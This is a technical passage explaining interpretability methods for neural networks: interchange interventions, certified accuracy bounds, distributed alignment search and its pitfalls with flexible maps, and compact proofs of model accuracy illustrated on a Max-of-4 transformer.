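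A third experiment shows why a high IIA within a group can be weak evidence. Li and colleagues tested whether a trained alignment in Llama-3.1-8B isolates the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was around 98% within the groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so even an intervention with no effect would pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment failed to capture language in general. The statements in the second experiment are better evidence because the successful group contained four different positions, and swaps between them should change the answer.

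This approach requires someone to supply a task and a candidate hypothesis. The experiments also mostly involve one variable at a time. With several interacting variables, small errors could add up until no large group of inputs passes the test.

### The cost of testing pairs

With $N$ inputs, there are $N^2$ ordered pairs of inputs for each variable, or $N^3$ combinations when two variables are taken from two different sources. The shape puzzle's 81 inputs make 6,561 pairs and 531,441 two-source combinations. The addition task's 1,000 inputs make a million pairs. There are about a trillion bracket strings of length 40, so testing every pair is impractical.

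Researchers therefore test a random sample and report the average, often without an error margin. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* supplies one. The researcher first states how inputs and interventions will be drawn, so that there is a definite true score to estimate. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding then gives the number of samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of that score with probability $1 - \delta$:

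$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 738 interventions, and a margin of 1 point takes about 18,400. The formula doesn't include the total number of pairs, so sampling avoids the quadratic growth in interventions but leaves some uncertainty.

This guarantee assumes the researcher chose $n$ beforehand. Someone who watches the running score and stops when it looks good will overstate the accuracy. The paper therefore also gives confidence sequences, which are intervals that are valid at every sample size at once, so the researcher can stop at any time.

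In the more efficient of its two versions, for each possible value of the true score, an imaginary gambler bets against that value as results come in. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the method rules out any value where the gambler reaches that multiple. When results vary little, as they do when nearly every intervention succeeds, the interval shrinks much faster than Hoeffding's.

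One of the paper's tests compared a handwritten-digit classifier with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. When each intervention swapped each kept unit with a probability of 10%, the two networks agreed 99% of the time. Certifying an IIA of at least 90% took 64 samples with the betting method and 1,141 with Hoeffding's. For the same simplified network, raising the swap probability to 50% lowered agreement to 69%, so no amount of sampling would have certified 90%.

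To help find counterexamples, a researcher can also mix ordinary sampling with sampling from suspicious interventions, then reweight the results so that the estimate still refers to the original distribution. In the digit experiment, this raised the number of samples needed to certify the 90% from 64 to 131.

A certified bound accounts only for sampling error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* states that the bound doesn't establish whether the hypothesis captures the network's causal structure. The trivial model of addition would easily pass. The bound also applies to an average, so a hypothesis certified at 99% can still fail on every input of a rare kind. The bound no longer holds if the inputs come from a different distribution. Each bound also holds for only one hypothesis, chosen in advance. A researcher who tests twenty and reports the best has to divide the permitted error probability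 among them, allowing 0.25% each for an overall 5%.

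## Interchange interventions with a learned alignment

A researcher who fixes the alignment in advance has to guess where the network stores each variable. The natural guess, a particular group of neurons, is often wrong because nothing in ordinary training gives each concept its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the 1980s idea that a concept can be a pattern across many neurons and that each neuron can take part in many concepts. In the rotated AND network, for example, each neuron held a mix of both inputs, so swapping single neurons failed.

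Even if every variable did have its own neurons, finding them by trial and error would be slow. A layer of 16 neurons contains 12,870 groups of eight, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For these two reasons, many researchers now train the alignment map. This makes the test usable on real language models, but it also creates a new way for a wrong hypothesis to pass, because a flexible enough map can itself perform the computation that the network is hypothesized to perform.

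### Distributed alignment search, step by step

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for a rotation of a layer's activations. A rotation multiplies the list of activations by an orthogonal matrix, which turns the axes without stretching anything. Each new coordinate is a weighted mix of neurons, and the rotation loses no information because it can be undone exactly. The search runs as follows:

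1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated coordinates $k$ that each variable may occupy. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Draw a base input and a source input. Swap the variable inside the algorithm and record its answer, which becomes the training label.
3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, and rotate both sets of activations.
4. Overwrite $k$ coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
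5. Compare the network's output with the label, adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with new pairs.
6. Freeze the rotation and measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

In symbols, if $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the network continues from

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big],$$

where $R$ is the rotation, $R^{\top}$ undoes it, and $P$ keeps the $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The training minimises

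$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{b,s} \log p\,(y_{b,s} \mid h'),$$

where $y_{b,s}$ is the algorithm's answer after the swap and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to that answer.

For the AND network, the right rotation turns the coordinates back by 20 degrees. The base (False, True) has activations 0.34 and 0.94, and the source (True, False) has 0.94 and −0.34. Rotating them back gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are the inputs. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives 1.28 and 0.60, the network's activations on (True, True). The network then outputs True, as the algorithm does. The failed swap of single neurons had given 0.94 and 0.94, which no input produces.

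Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on networks trained to solve the puzzle about two pairs of shapes, with random vectors in place of the shapes. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA for the algorithm that checks both pairs and compares the results. The best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. IIA stayed near 50%, or chance, for an alternative algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else in the last step. These scores are a weak check because Geiger and colleagues measured them on the same pairs they used to train the rotation. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, later found the same pattern on held-out pairs.

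A second experiment shows that DAS can give a perfect score even when the intermediate variable is wrong. The network was BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For instance, if a man is in a taxi, he is in a car. The algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation, and another for whether the first word entails the second. At layer 9, with 256 coordinates for each variable, IIA was 100%. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the coordinates for entailment, to test whether part of them held only the identity of the first word. That hypothesis scored 98%. The network apparently stored the two words separately, and copying both from the source has the same effect as copying the relation between them. In the network for the equality puzzle, the same attempt to split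 the variable scored about 51%, so that layer does seem to store the equality itself.

### Alpaca, and what the search costs

DAS still requires the researcher to choose $k$. In a layer with 1,024 activations, a thorough search would have to try every value from 1 to 1,024. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns $k$ by training the boundary between the copied coordinates and the rest. At first, it copies each rotated coordinate from the source only partially, with a weight between 0 and 1. The boundary sharpens during training until each coordinate is copied either fully or not at all.

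The researchers applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to say "yes" only if a price lies between two given amounts. Alpaca answered 85% of such questions correctly. The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task.

| Variable that the algorithm computes | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 90% | about 50% |
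| The same, and is it below the upper bound? | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 70% | about 60% |
| The two bounds, stored as one interval | 72% | about 60% |

Each score is the best over three training runs and all the layers and word positions tried, which favours lucky results. But each evaluation used about a thousand examples, so the sampling error is around one percentage point, and luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 points or more between the two pairs of hypotheses. The midpoint's 70% is only about 10 points above the score of an untrained, random rotation.

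The evidence from questions that Alpaca got wrong is less convincing. The algorithm with both bounds had an IIA of 71% on these questions, and Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism for them but narrowly misses the right output. However, because there are only two possible answers, a swap with no effect would also score well above zero. For example, if Alpaca wrongly answers "no" and the swap should change the correct answer from "yes" to "no", the unchanged "no" counts as a success.

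The transfer tests are stronger. A rotation trained only on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 94%, and it scored 95% on the range from $2.51 to $5.51 without further training. With irrelevant sentences in front of the question, IIA was 83%, against a task accuracy of 84%. IIA was also 83% when the instruction asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". A rotation that had only fitted quirks of the training questions would be unlikely to score this well under all three changes.

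One alignment took about an hour and a half on a single A100, a graphics processor common in data centres at the time. The full study took about two weeks on two machines with eight A100s each, or roughly 5,400 processor-hours, because the researchers had to repeat the search for each hypothesis, layer, word position and random seed. Memory limits the method more than computing time does. Alpaca represents each word or part of a word with 4,096 activations, so the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries. Aligning ten positions jointly would require a matrix with 1.6 billion entries, more than Wu and colleagues could train on one A100, while a model with 176 billion parameters would need 205 million entries for a single position. The resources needed therefore depend more on the width of the aligned activations than on the total size of the model.

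### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

The general definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Any invertible function would do, and a network could store a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, so there is some reason to allow more flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that allowing all of them makes the test empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable. This holds for text, and for images made of pixels with a limited range of values.
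2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never completely discards information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one set of activations from which the network would give that answer, with no tie.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
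5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a perfect abstraction of the network, meaning that some choice of map gives an IIA of 100%. The algorithm must give the right final answers, because the test includes runs in which nothing changes, but it can have any intermediate variables, however unlike the network it is.

The AND task illustrates the proof. Suppose we number the four inputs 1 for (True, True), 2 for (True, False), 3 for (False, True), and 4 for (False, False). Suppose also that a map with two coordinates sends the network's activations on input 1 to the pair (1, 1), those on input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate alone then identifies the whole input. The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, and the second is the spare.

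Swapping the first coordinate, with input 3 as the base and input 2 as the source, gives (2, 3). No ordinary input produces this pair, so the map can send it back to any activations that it has not already used. If the hypothesised variable is the first input, the algorithm takes True from the source and True from the base and outputs True, so the map should send (2, 3) to activations that make the network output True.

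A rival algorithm might compute AND by checking whether the inputs agree and then whether the first one is True. Its variable is "the inputs agree", which is false for the source, so after the same swap it outputs False. The map for this algorithm sends (2, 3) to activations that make the network output False. The map can set the output for each of the twelve mixed pairs separately, as a lookup table would. Each algorithm scores 100% with its own map, even though the network and its ordinary outputs are the same in both cases.

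This construction relies on the assumptions. The map can recover the complete input from the activations because no two inputs share them. A suitable destination always exists because every answer is reachable from every layer. Small enough changes to that destination don't alter the answer, so nearby activations are suitable too, and there is room to give each of the countably many mixed states its own destination while keeping the map invertible. For deeper networks, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry earlier variables forward.

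The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised transformer satisfies the second assumption with probability one, if one ignores numerical rounding. The third can fail when a model has too few dimensions for every word in its vocabulary to be a possible top choice, though they cite evidence that this is rare in practice. Limiting the map is a better way to avoid the theorem's conclusion than disputing its assumptions.

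### What flexible maps do in experiments

An existence proof doesn't show that training would find such a map. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the equality experiments with three kinds of map: ones that pick out individual neurons, rotations, and reversible residual networks (RevNets), which are neural networks that can be run backwards exactly. Adding layers to a RevNet makes the map more flexible.

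The networks had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the puzzle with over 99% accuracy. With rotations, the two algorithms that compute equalities did well in the first layer and much worse in the third, which could suggest that the equalities are available early and that later layers combine them into the final answer. With a ten-layer RevNet instead, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the equalities are represented.

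The algorithm that stores the first object remained near 50% even with the RevNet. This seems to contradict the theorem, but a follow-up experiment suggests that the map's limits are the reason. The RevNet reached over 99% on the same interventions it was trained on when there were 1,000 of them, but never got above 55% when trained on 1.28 million. The information was still present, since no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs had the same activations, but the network had placed inputs with the same two equality values very close together. A map of ordinary size could memorise a thousand cases but could not separate the objects in general. A flexible map therefore does not make every hypothesis pass in practice, although which ones fail depends partly on the map's size.

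They also tried untrained networks with random weights. Although these networks had learned nothing about equality, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer for the algorithm that computes both equalities. As training proceeded, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

The experiments on language models used indirect object identification. The model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was introduced first or second, then outputs the other person's name. An interchange intervention keeps the two names from the base input and takes this variable from the source input.

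The models came from Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout their training. Sutter and colleagues used models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and intervened at the middle layer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. With a RevNet as the map, however, IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. After full training, they could also align the algorithm with the two smaller models that never learned the task, but less accurately. They suggest that the small models' activations had become so similar to each other late in training that the map could no longer extract the information needed for the alignment.

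A model that can't do the task can still agree with the algorithm every time, because IIA in this experiment covers only runs with a swap. When nothing changes, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the model gives its usual wrong answer. When something does change, the result is a mixed state that the model doesn't reach by itself. The trained map determines which activations that state becomes, and it can produce ones that lead to the right name.

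Snapshots of the 410-million-parameter model during training show how much the result depends on the map. The model started to solve the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA at every snapshot, including the first. One- and two-layer RevNets reached perfect IIA only as training advanced. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's ability much more closely.

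### Is a linear map the right restriction?

The simplest reply is to restrict the alignment to rotations again, or to linear maps more generally. The theorem doesn't cover them, because its construction sets each mixed state separately, which a rotation can't do. For a layer of 16 neurons, a rotation has only 120 adjustable numbers, and the same rotation must work for every pair of inputs. The Pythia results also favour this restriction, since a useful measure should rise when the model learns the task.

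Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say that they "cannot make this intuition formal". The restriction assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces, so an experiment that uses the restriction can't also be neutral evidence for that assumption. If the assumption is false for some variable, a correct algorithm will get a low score.

How often this happens is unclear. The cited evidence includes language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These shapes are a less serious problem for DAS than representations in which no linear subspace holds the variable separately from the others. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate as easily as a single direction. The cited evidence also includes representations of the more serious kind, found in recurrent neural networks trained on sequences.

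Linearity doesn't rule out false positives either. The entailment variable in BERT scored 100% with a rotation. Geiger and colleagues had also run DAS on networks with random weights. They could not raise IIA in small networks, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because a wide random layer contains many accidental structures for the search to exploit. Even a linear map has plenty of room to overfit in a wide layer. In Alpaca, a rotation has over 8 million adjustable parameters, and Wu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples.

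The linear maps on Pythia showed a milder version of the same problem. Their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the rotation may also have learned part of the task. In the Alpaca study, the first algorithm had an IIA of 90%, while the model's accuracy was 85%. Wu and colleagues attribute such cases to swaps that happen to put the model in a better state. Both explanations are possible, and IIA alone can't show which is right.

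### Generalisation and control tasks

A map that works like a lookup table should fail on cases outside the table, which makes generalisation an attractive requirement. The experiments support it in part. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The hypothesised algorithm doesn't depend on which names appear, so an alignment that had found its variable should have worked on the new names too.

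The usual test on held-out examples is not enough, however. The perfect scores on untrained Pythia models came from held-out sentences that were built in the same way as the training sentences, and the map had learned enough about their common features to handle them. The test has to change something that the algorithm ignores but a memorising map would rely on.

Wu and colleagues made this comparison most directly. They ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA model, the type Alpaca is based on, with random weights. IIA ranged from 0% to 69% across positions, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 66%. In some cases the trained rotation had only pushed the model towards saying "yes" or "no" at all, and they found that it could equally well push the model towards "dog" and "give". This alignment's IIA fell to 0% on all the changed questions that Alpaca's alignments had survived,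 and also on a second LLaMA with different random weights.

This is good evidence that the alignments in Alpaca are more than a product of the search. But the requirement is easier to apply to successes than to failures. If an alignment doesn't transfer, the algorithm may be wrong, or the algorithm may be right and the map may have latched onto a detail of the training set. The researcher also has to decide which changes are fair. (The new inputs here only test the map. Using the algorithm itself to predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is a separate test.)

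Control tasks measure what the map can do without help from the network. They come from an older debate about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe may itself learn to compute the variable, so researchers trained the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it did as well on these as on the real labels, its accuracy reflected its own capacity to memorise. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied this idea to interchange interventions in 2024.

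Random weights and random rotations serve a similar purpose, and they distinguish the cases above quite well. With the eight-layer RevNet, IIA on Pythia was close to 100% both before and after Pythia was trained, so the score gives no information about what the model learned. At one layer and position in Alpaca, a random rotation lowered the IIA of the two-bound algorithm from 83% to 53%, so most of the score above chance depended on choosing the right directions. This shows that the directions matter, but a trained rotation could still have found accidental ones. Repeating the whole search on an untrained model is the better control because it gives the map the same opportunity to overfit.

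Comparing against a control leaves open which control is fair and how large the difference must be. An untrained network's activations still preserve the whole input, and a powerful map can build on that. The debate about probes produced several competing proposals and no agreement. One was to report accuracy at every level of complexity instead of choosing a single probe. The Pythia results suggest that this would be informative, because the complexity needed for a perfect score fell as the model learned the task. But no principle determines how many points of IIA should justify another layer in the map, which is the dilemma in the title of Sutter's paper.

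### Making the map part of the hypothesis

Another reply is to accept that no choice of maps is neutral and make the permitted maps part of the researcher's claim. Sutter and colleagues provide a definition for this, under which an algorithm can be an abstraction of a network relative to a stated family of maps. "The third layer implements this algorithm under a rotation" and "the third layer implements it under a ten-layer RevNet" are then different hypotheses, so there is no contradiction in the first being false and the second nearly true, as they were in the equality experiments.

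This removes an ambiguity that had made the theorem seem more damaging than it is. The theorem shows that a claim with no restriction on the map is trivial, but it does not affect claims that restrict the map to rotations. The change also makes scores comparable, since hypotheses tested with different maps are no longer ranked on the same scale.

A hypothesis that allows an eight-layer RevNet as the alignment map may be true of Pythia both after training and before the model has seen any text, so not every such claim is worth having. Readers who know the family of maps can check for this, for example with the control on an untrained network. The number of coordinates and the inputs used to train the map also matter, because the results above changed with each of them. An IIA from a learned alignment is hard to interpret without this information.

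### A swap can work by another route

Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda raised a different objection in 2024, which is that swaps can succeed through the wrong part of the network. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the argument, changing a subspace can alter the model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, even when the subspace doesn't control the feature in ordinary runs.

Three neurons are enough to see how. Suppose a network receives a number $x$ and has activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is $x$, and it comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron holds $x$ but has no effect, and the second has an effect but is always zero. Now rotate the coordinates so that one axis points equally along the first and second neurons, and swap only that coordinate between a base $b$ and a source $s$. The activations become

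$$\left(\frac{b+s}{2},\ \frac{s-b}{2},\ b\right),$$

and the output is $2 \cdot \frac{s-b}{2} + b = s$. Every swap changes the output exactly as it would if this coordinate held the variable, so IIA is 100%. Yet the third neuron, which does the work in every ordinary run, still holds the base's value. The swap picked up information from a neuron with no effect and wrote it into a neuron that is normally silent.

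Restricting the map to be linear doesn't prevent this problem, because the map here is a rotation. The transfer tests don't detect it either, because the swap works for every pair of numbers. A larger swap exposes it. If the researcher replaces both the first and the second neuron with their values on the source, the activations are $(s, 0, b)$ and the output stays at $b$. This swap copies more of the source but has less effect, which shouldn't happen if the smaller subspace carried the variable.

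Wu, Geiger and several of their co-authors replied in the same year that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the swaps, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. (Geiger co-wrote both papers.) Part of the disagreement is about words. In the example, the chosen direction does control the output when someone intervenes on it, which is enough for a researcher who only wants to steer the network. A mechanistic hypothesis usually also claims that the network uses this direction when nobody intervenes, and the objection still applies to that claim. The small example can't show how often trained networks contain such paths, which is an empirical question.

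### Several algorithms for one network

Finally, Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues as showing that several algorithms can be causally aligned with the same network, and that a single algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. A high IIA therefore supports a hypothesis without ruling out other hypotheses. Wu and colleagues had already written that even a score of 100% would identify one correct structure, and that there might be others.

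Some of these ties are harmless because one algorithm is an under-specified version of the other, so both can be true. Of the two successful algorithms for Alpaca, one specifies the check against the lower bound and leaves the rest to the final step, while the other specifies both checks. For the equality networks, the algorithm with two equalities and the one with only the first likewise both passed.

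The tie matters when the algorithms have incompatible steps, as in the two ways of computing AND. If both have a perfect score under the permitted maps, running more of the same swaps won't distinguish them. A researcher can look for an intervention for which they give different outputs under a single shared map, or restrict the maps further, but must already have thought of both algorithms. DAS only searches for places where a given algorithm might fit, and Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms.

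## Compact proofs of model accuracy

Testing a network on sampled inputs can miss failures on other inputs, whereas a proof about its accuracy covers every input in a stated set. The simplest proof is to run the network on the whole set and count the correct answers, but this is impractical for all but the smallest tasks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed using a mechanistic explanation to shorten the proof. Someone who knows how a network arrives at its answers should be able to prove that it is usually right without trying every input, much as a programmer can prove that mergesort works without sorting every possible list. If the explanation is wrong, the shortened proof should guarantee a lower accuracy.

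### The theorem and the verifier

The theorem to prove is that the network's expected score is at least some number $b$:

$$\bar{s} = \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \geq b.$$

Here $M$ is the network, $t$ is an input, $l$ is its correct answer, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs and answers. The function $f$ scores each output. Gross and colleagues use a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so $\bar{s}$ is the network's accuracy.

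The proof combines a computation with an argument. The computation is a program $C$, the verifier, which reads the network's weights and returns a number. The argument is ordinary mathematics, and it shows that for any weights $M'$ of the same architecture,

$$C(M') \leq \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, M'(t))\big].$$

A verifier with this property is sound, and running it on the trained weights gives $b$. Because the argument covers all possible weights, a researcher can write it once and rerun only the verifier for each new network.

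The explanation helps determine which quantities the verifier computes exactly and which it replaces with estimates that take less compute. The bound holds even if the explanation is false, because the theorem doesn't assume that it is true.

Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length and tightness. The argument is much shorter than the list of weights, so they measure length by the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs. Tightness is $b/\bar{s}$, the share of the true accuracy that the proof guarantees.

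A short proof or a tight bound alone is easy to get without knowing how the network works. A verifier that always returns 0 is sound and takes no time, but its bound is vacuous. Running the network on every input gives a tightness of 1 but the longest proof. An explanation is valuable when it yields a proof that is far shorter than brute force and still gives a reasonably tight bound.

### Pessimal ablation

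Causal scrubbing replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with values from random inputs, while a compact proof uses the values that hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case replacement a pessimal ablation.

The exclusive-or network always returns the first bit. Resampling that bit didn't expose the wrong hypothesis that the network returns the second bit, because the accuracy stayed at 50%. Pessimal ablation does expose it, because setting the first bit to whichever value produces the wrong answer on each input lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 0%.

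For the network that adds 2 to its sum, resampling the last entry left the mean error at 2. The worst choice of that entry gives an error of 4 on half the inputs and 2 on the rest, so the proof can guarantee only a mean error of at most 3.

Cancellation between inputs can't inflate the bound, for a simple reason. For an input $t$, let $S(t)$ be the set of runs in which the unexplained parts take any value that the proof allows. The network's real run is one of them, so

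$$\min_{r \in S(t)} \text{score}(r) \leq \text{score}(t).$$

This holds for each input, so it also holds for the average. A random member of $S(t)$ may score higher than the real run, so a scrubbed network can outperform the original. In the hash example, scrubbing raised the average from 0.25 points to about 2.6, but a sound proof could guarantee at most 0.25.

Pessimal ablation also penalises cancellation within a single run, which interchange interventions can miss. In the earlier example, the explanation includes only the induction head that adds 10 to the right answer's score. It omits the inhibitory head, which subtracts 3, and the components that add the 3 back. A verifier that bounds the omitted parts separately must assume that the 3 is subtracted and not added back, so it can guarantee only 7. It could guarantee the full 10 by computing the unexplained parts together, but the proof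 would be longer.

The worst case may combine values that never occur together, and finding it for every input would take as long as brute force. Gross and colleagues therefore use relaxations, which replace the real inputs with a smaller set of artificial cases. They prove that if the network passes these cases, it also gets the corresponding real inputs right.

### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

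Gross and colleagues tried the method on a task called Max-of-4, in which the network has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible input sequences, few enough to check the proofs against brute force. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, each on 384,000 sequences, less than 2.5% of the total. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

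These transformers have one layer with one attention head and no MLP. If we leave out some small terms for position, the network computes a list of 64 output scores, one for each possible answer:

$$\text{scores} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\, \text{OV}(t_i) + \text{direct}(t_4), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{a(t_4,\,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{a(t_4,\,t_j)}}.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are the attention from the last position to each number. The QK circuit sets $a$. The OV circuit determines what an attended number adds to the output scores, and the direct path carries the last number straight to the output.

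According to the explanation, the network attends more to larger numbers and copies whichever number it attends to. The attention value $a$ rises by 1.236 on average when a number increases by 1, which multiplies the attention by about 3.4. In the sequence (10, 40, 38, 5), the 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 38, or 92% of the total, so the scores mostly reflect the OV circuit's output for 40.

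Several measurements support this account. The values of $a$ form a 64-by-64 table. A singular value decomposition splits this table into rank-one patterns ordered by size, each the outer product of two lists of 64 numbers. The largest pattern is about 620 times the size of the next. It hardly depends on the last number in the sequence, and it grows with the number being attended to. The OV circuit gives the highest score to the attended number, except for roughly the seven smallest numbers. Those exceptions rarely matter, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. Removing the effect of position on attention changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

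### Three proofs with different amounts of explanation

The brute-force proof ignores the account and runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences.

The cubic proof separates the network into the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path, and uses the fact that position has little effect. In the sequence (10, 50, 30, 20), the 10 and the 30 both draw some attention away from the 50. Attention produces a weighted average, which is most extreme when all the weight falls on an extreme value. Gross and colleagues extend this fact to show that a mixture of distractors can do no more harm than the worst of them repeated. If the network is right on (10, 50, 10, 20) and (30, 50, 30, 20), even with the worst possible effect of position, it is also right on the original sequence. The verifier therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one distractor, and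 the number of these grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, whatever the length of the sequence.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it relies on the claim that attention grows with a number's size. In one of the networks, copying the largest number usually gave the right answer a lead of at least 7 points. A distractor could add about 43 points to a wrong answer if it received as much attention as the largest number. A distractor only 1 below the largest gets less attention but can still add about 13 points, enough to overturn the answer. This falls to about 1.1 points at 3 below and 0.3 at 4 below. For all distractors beyond a certain gap, the verifier therefore uses the largest contribution any of them could make, instead of checking each one. It counts the network as wrong on any sequence that contains a closer distractor.

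| Proof | What it uses from the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | The separate paths, the small effect of position | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | The above, and the low attention to numbers well below the largest | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |

The bounds are averages over the 151 networks. The first proof takes about 140 trillion operations, the cubic proof 34 million, and the third 2 million. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. The third is only 16 times shorter than the cubic proof, yet its bound is another 25 points lower.

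Unexplained dimensions measure how much the verifier still has to look up instead of deriving it from the explanation. The brute-force proof treats the network as a table with 64 output scores for each of the $2^{24}$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ numbers. Splitting the network into paths reduces this to three 64-by-64 tables and two small ones for position, or about 12,800 numbers. This count assumes that the network has the structure the explanation describes, so a false explanation can also leave few dimensions unexplained, and only the bound will reveal the error.

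Gross and colleagues ran 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic variants. The variants combine ten ways of bounding the leftovers in the attention table, five ways of handling the direct path, and two ways of putting the parts together. Replacing the attention table with its largest pattern and bounding the rest gave an accuracy bound of 0.675. Doing the same for the direct path as well gave 0.610, and the treatment of both that took the least computation gave 0.283.

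The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the sequence. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%, compared with an estimated true accuracy of 99.5%.

These lengths measure the work of checking a proof but not of finding it. The sub-cubic verifier needs a table of gaps, and the simplest way to compute that table takes longer than brute force. Gross and colleagues think this step would be easy to speed up. The lengths also exclude the human effort of reverse-engineering the network and writing the argument.

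### Whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound

For compact proofs to work as a test of explanations, a better explanation should produce a tighter bound when the proofs are the same length. Length must be held fixed because, across all 102 strategies, the proofs that use more of the explanation are shorter but have looser bounds. An explanation compresses the network, and unless the compression is perfect, using more of it loses more detail.

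Gross and colleagues made such a comparison for the strategies that replace the attention table with a single rank-one pattern. This replacement is more faithful for some of the 151 networks than for others, as measured by the ratio of the largest pattern's size to the second-largest's. Networks with a higher ratio tended to have tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for the "svd" strategy, where the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness ($R^2 = 0.41$). For longer sequences and a larger vocabulary, $R^2$ for the same strategy was between 0.22 and 0.42.

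This is modest evidence. According to the fitted line, a network whose ratio is one standard deviation above average has a bound only about 2.6 percentage points tighter. The connection is also partly built in, because the "svd" strategy bounds the error of the replacement by the size of the largest pattern left over, which is closely related to the second-largest pattern in the original table. Networks with a large second pattern therefore get a looser bound. The result confirms that this verifier gives a looser bound when the approximation is less faithful, as it should, but it is weak support for a general law relating explanations to bounds. The experiment also tested one explanation on different networks with the same architecture, rather than comparing different explanations of one network.

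### What is proved and what is inferred

If the argument is sound and the verifier ran correctly, it follows deductively that the network's accuracy is at least $b$, whatever anyone believes about its mechanism. The 2024 work has two small limitations. The argument concerns real numbers, while the verifier and the network use rounded floating-point numbers, and Gross and colleagues left this gap for later. They also only sketch the argument for some of the sub-cubic steps.

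A false explanation can't push the bound above the true accuracy. For example, the sub-cubic theorem holds for every possible table of gaps, so a researcher could fill the table with random numbers and still get a valid bound, though probably a poor one. If a gap is too small, the worst case includes distractors that are too close, and the verifier may reject the whole group. If it is too large, more sequences count as errors from the start.

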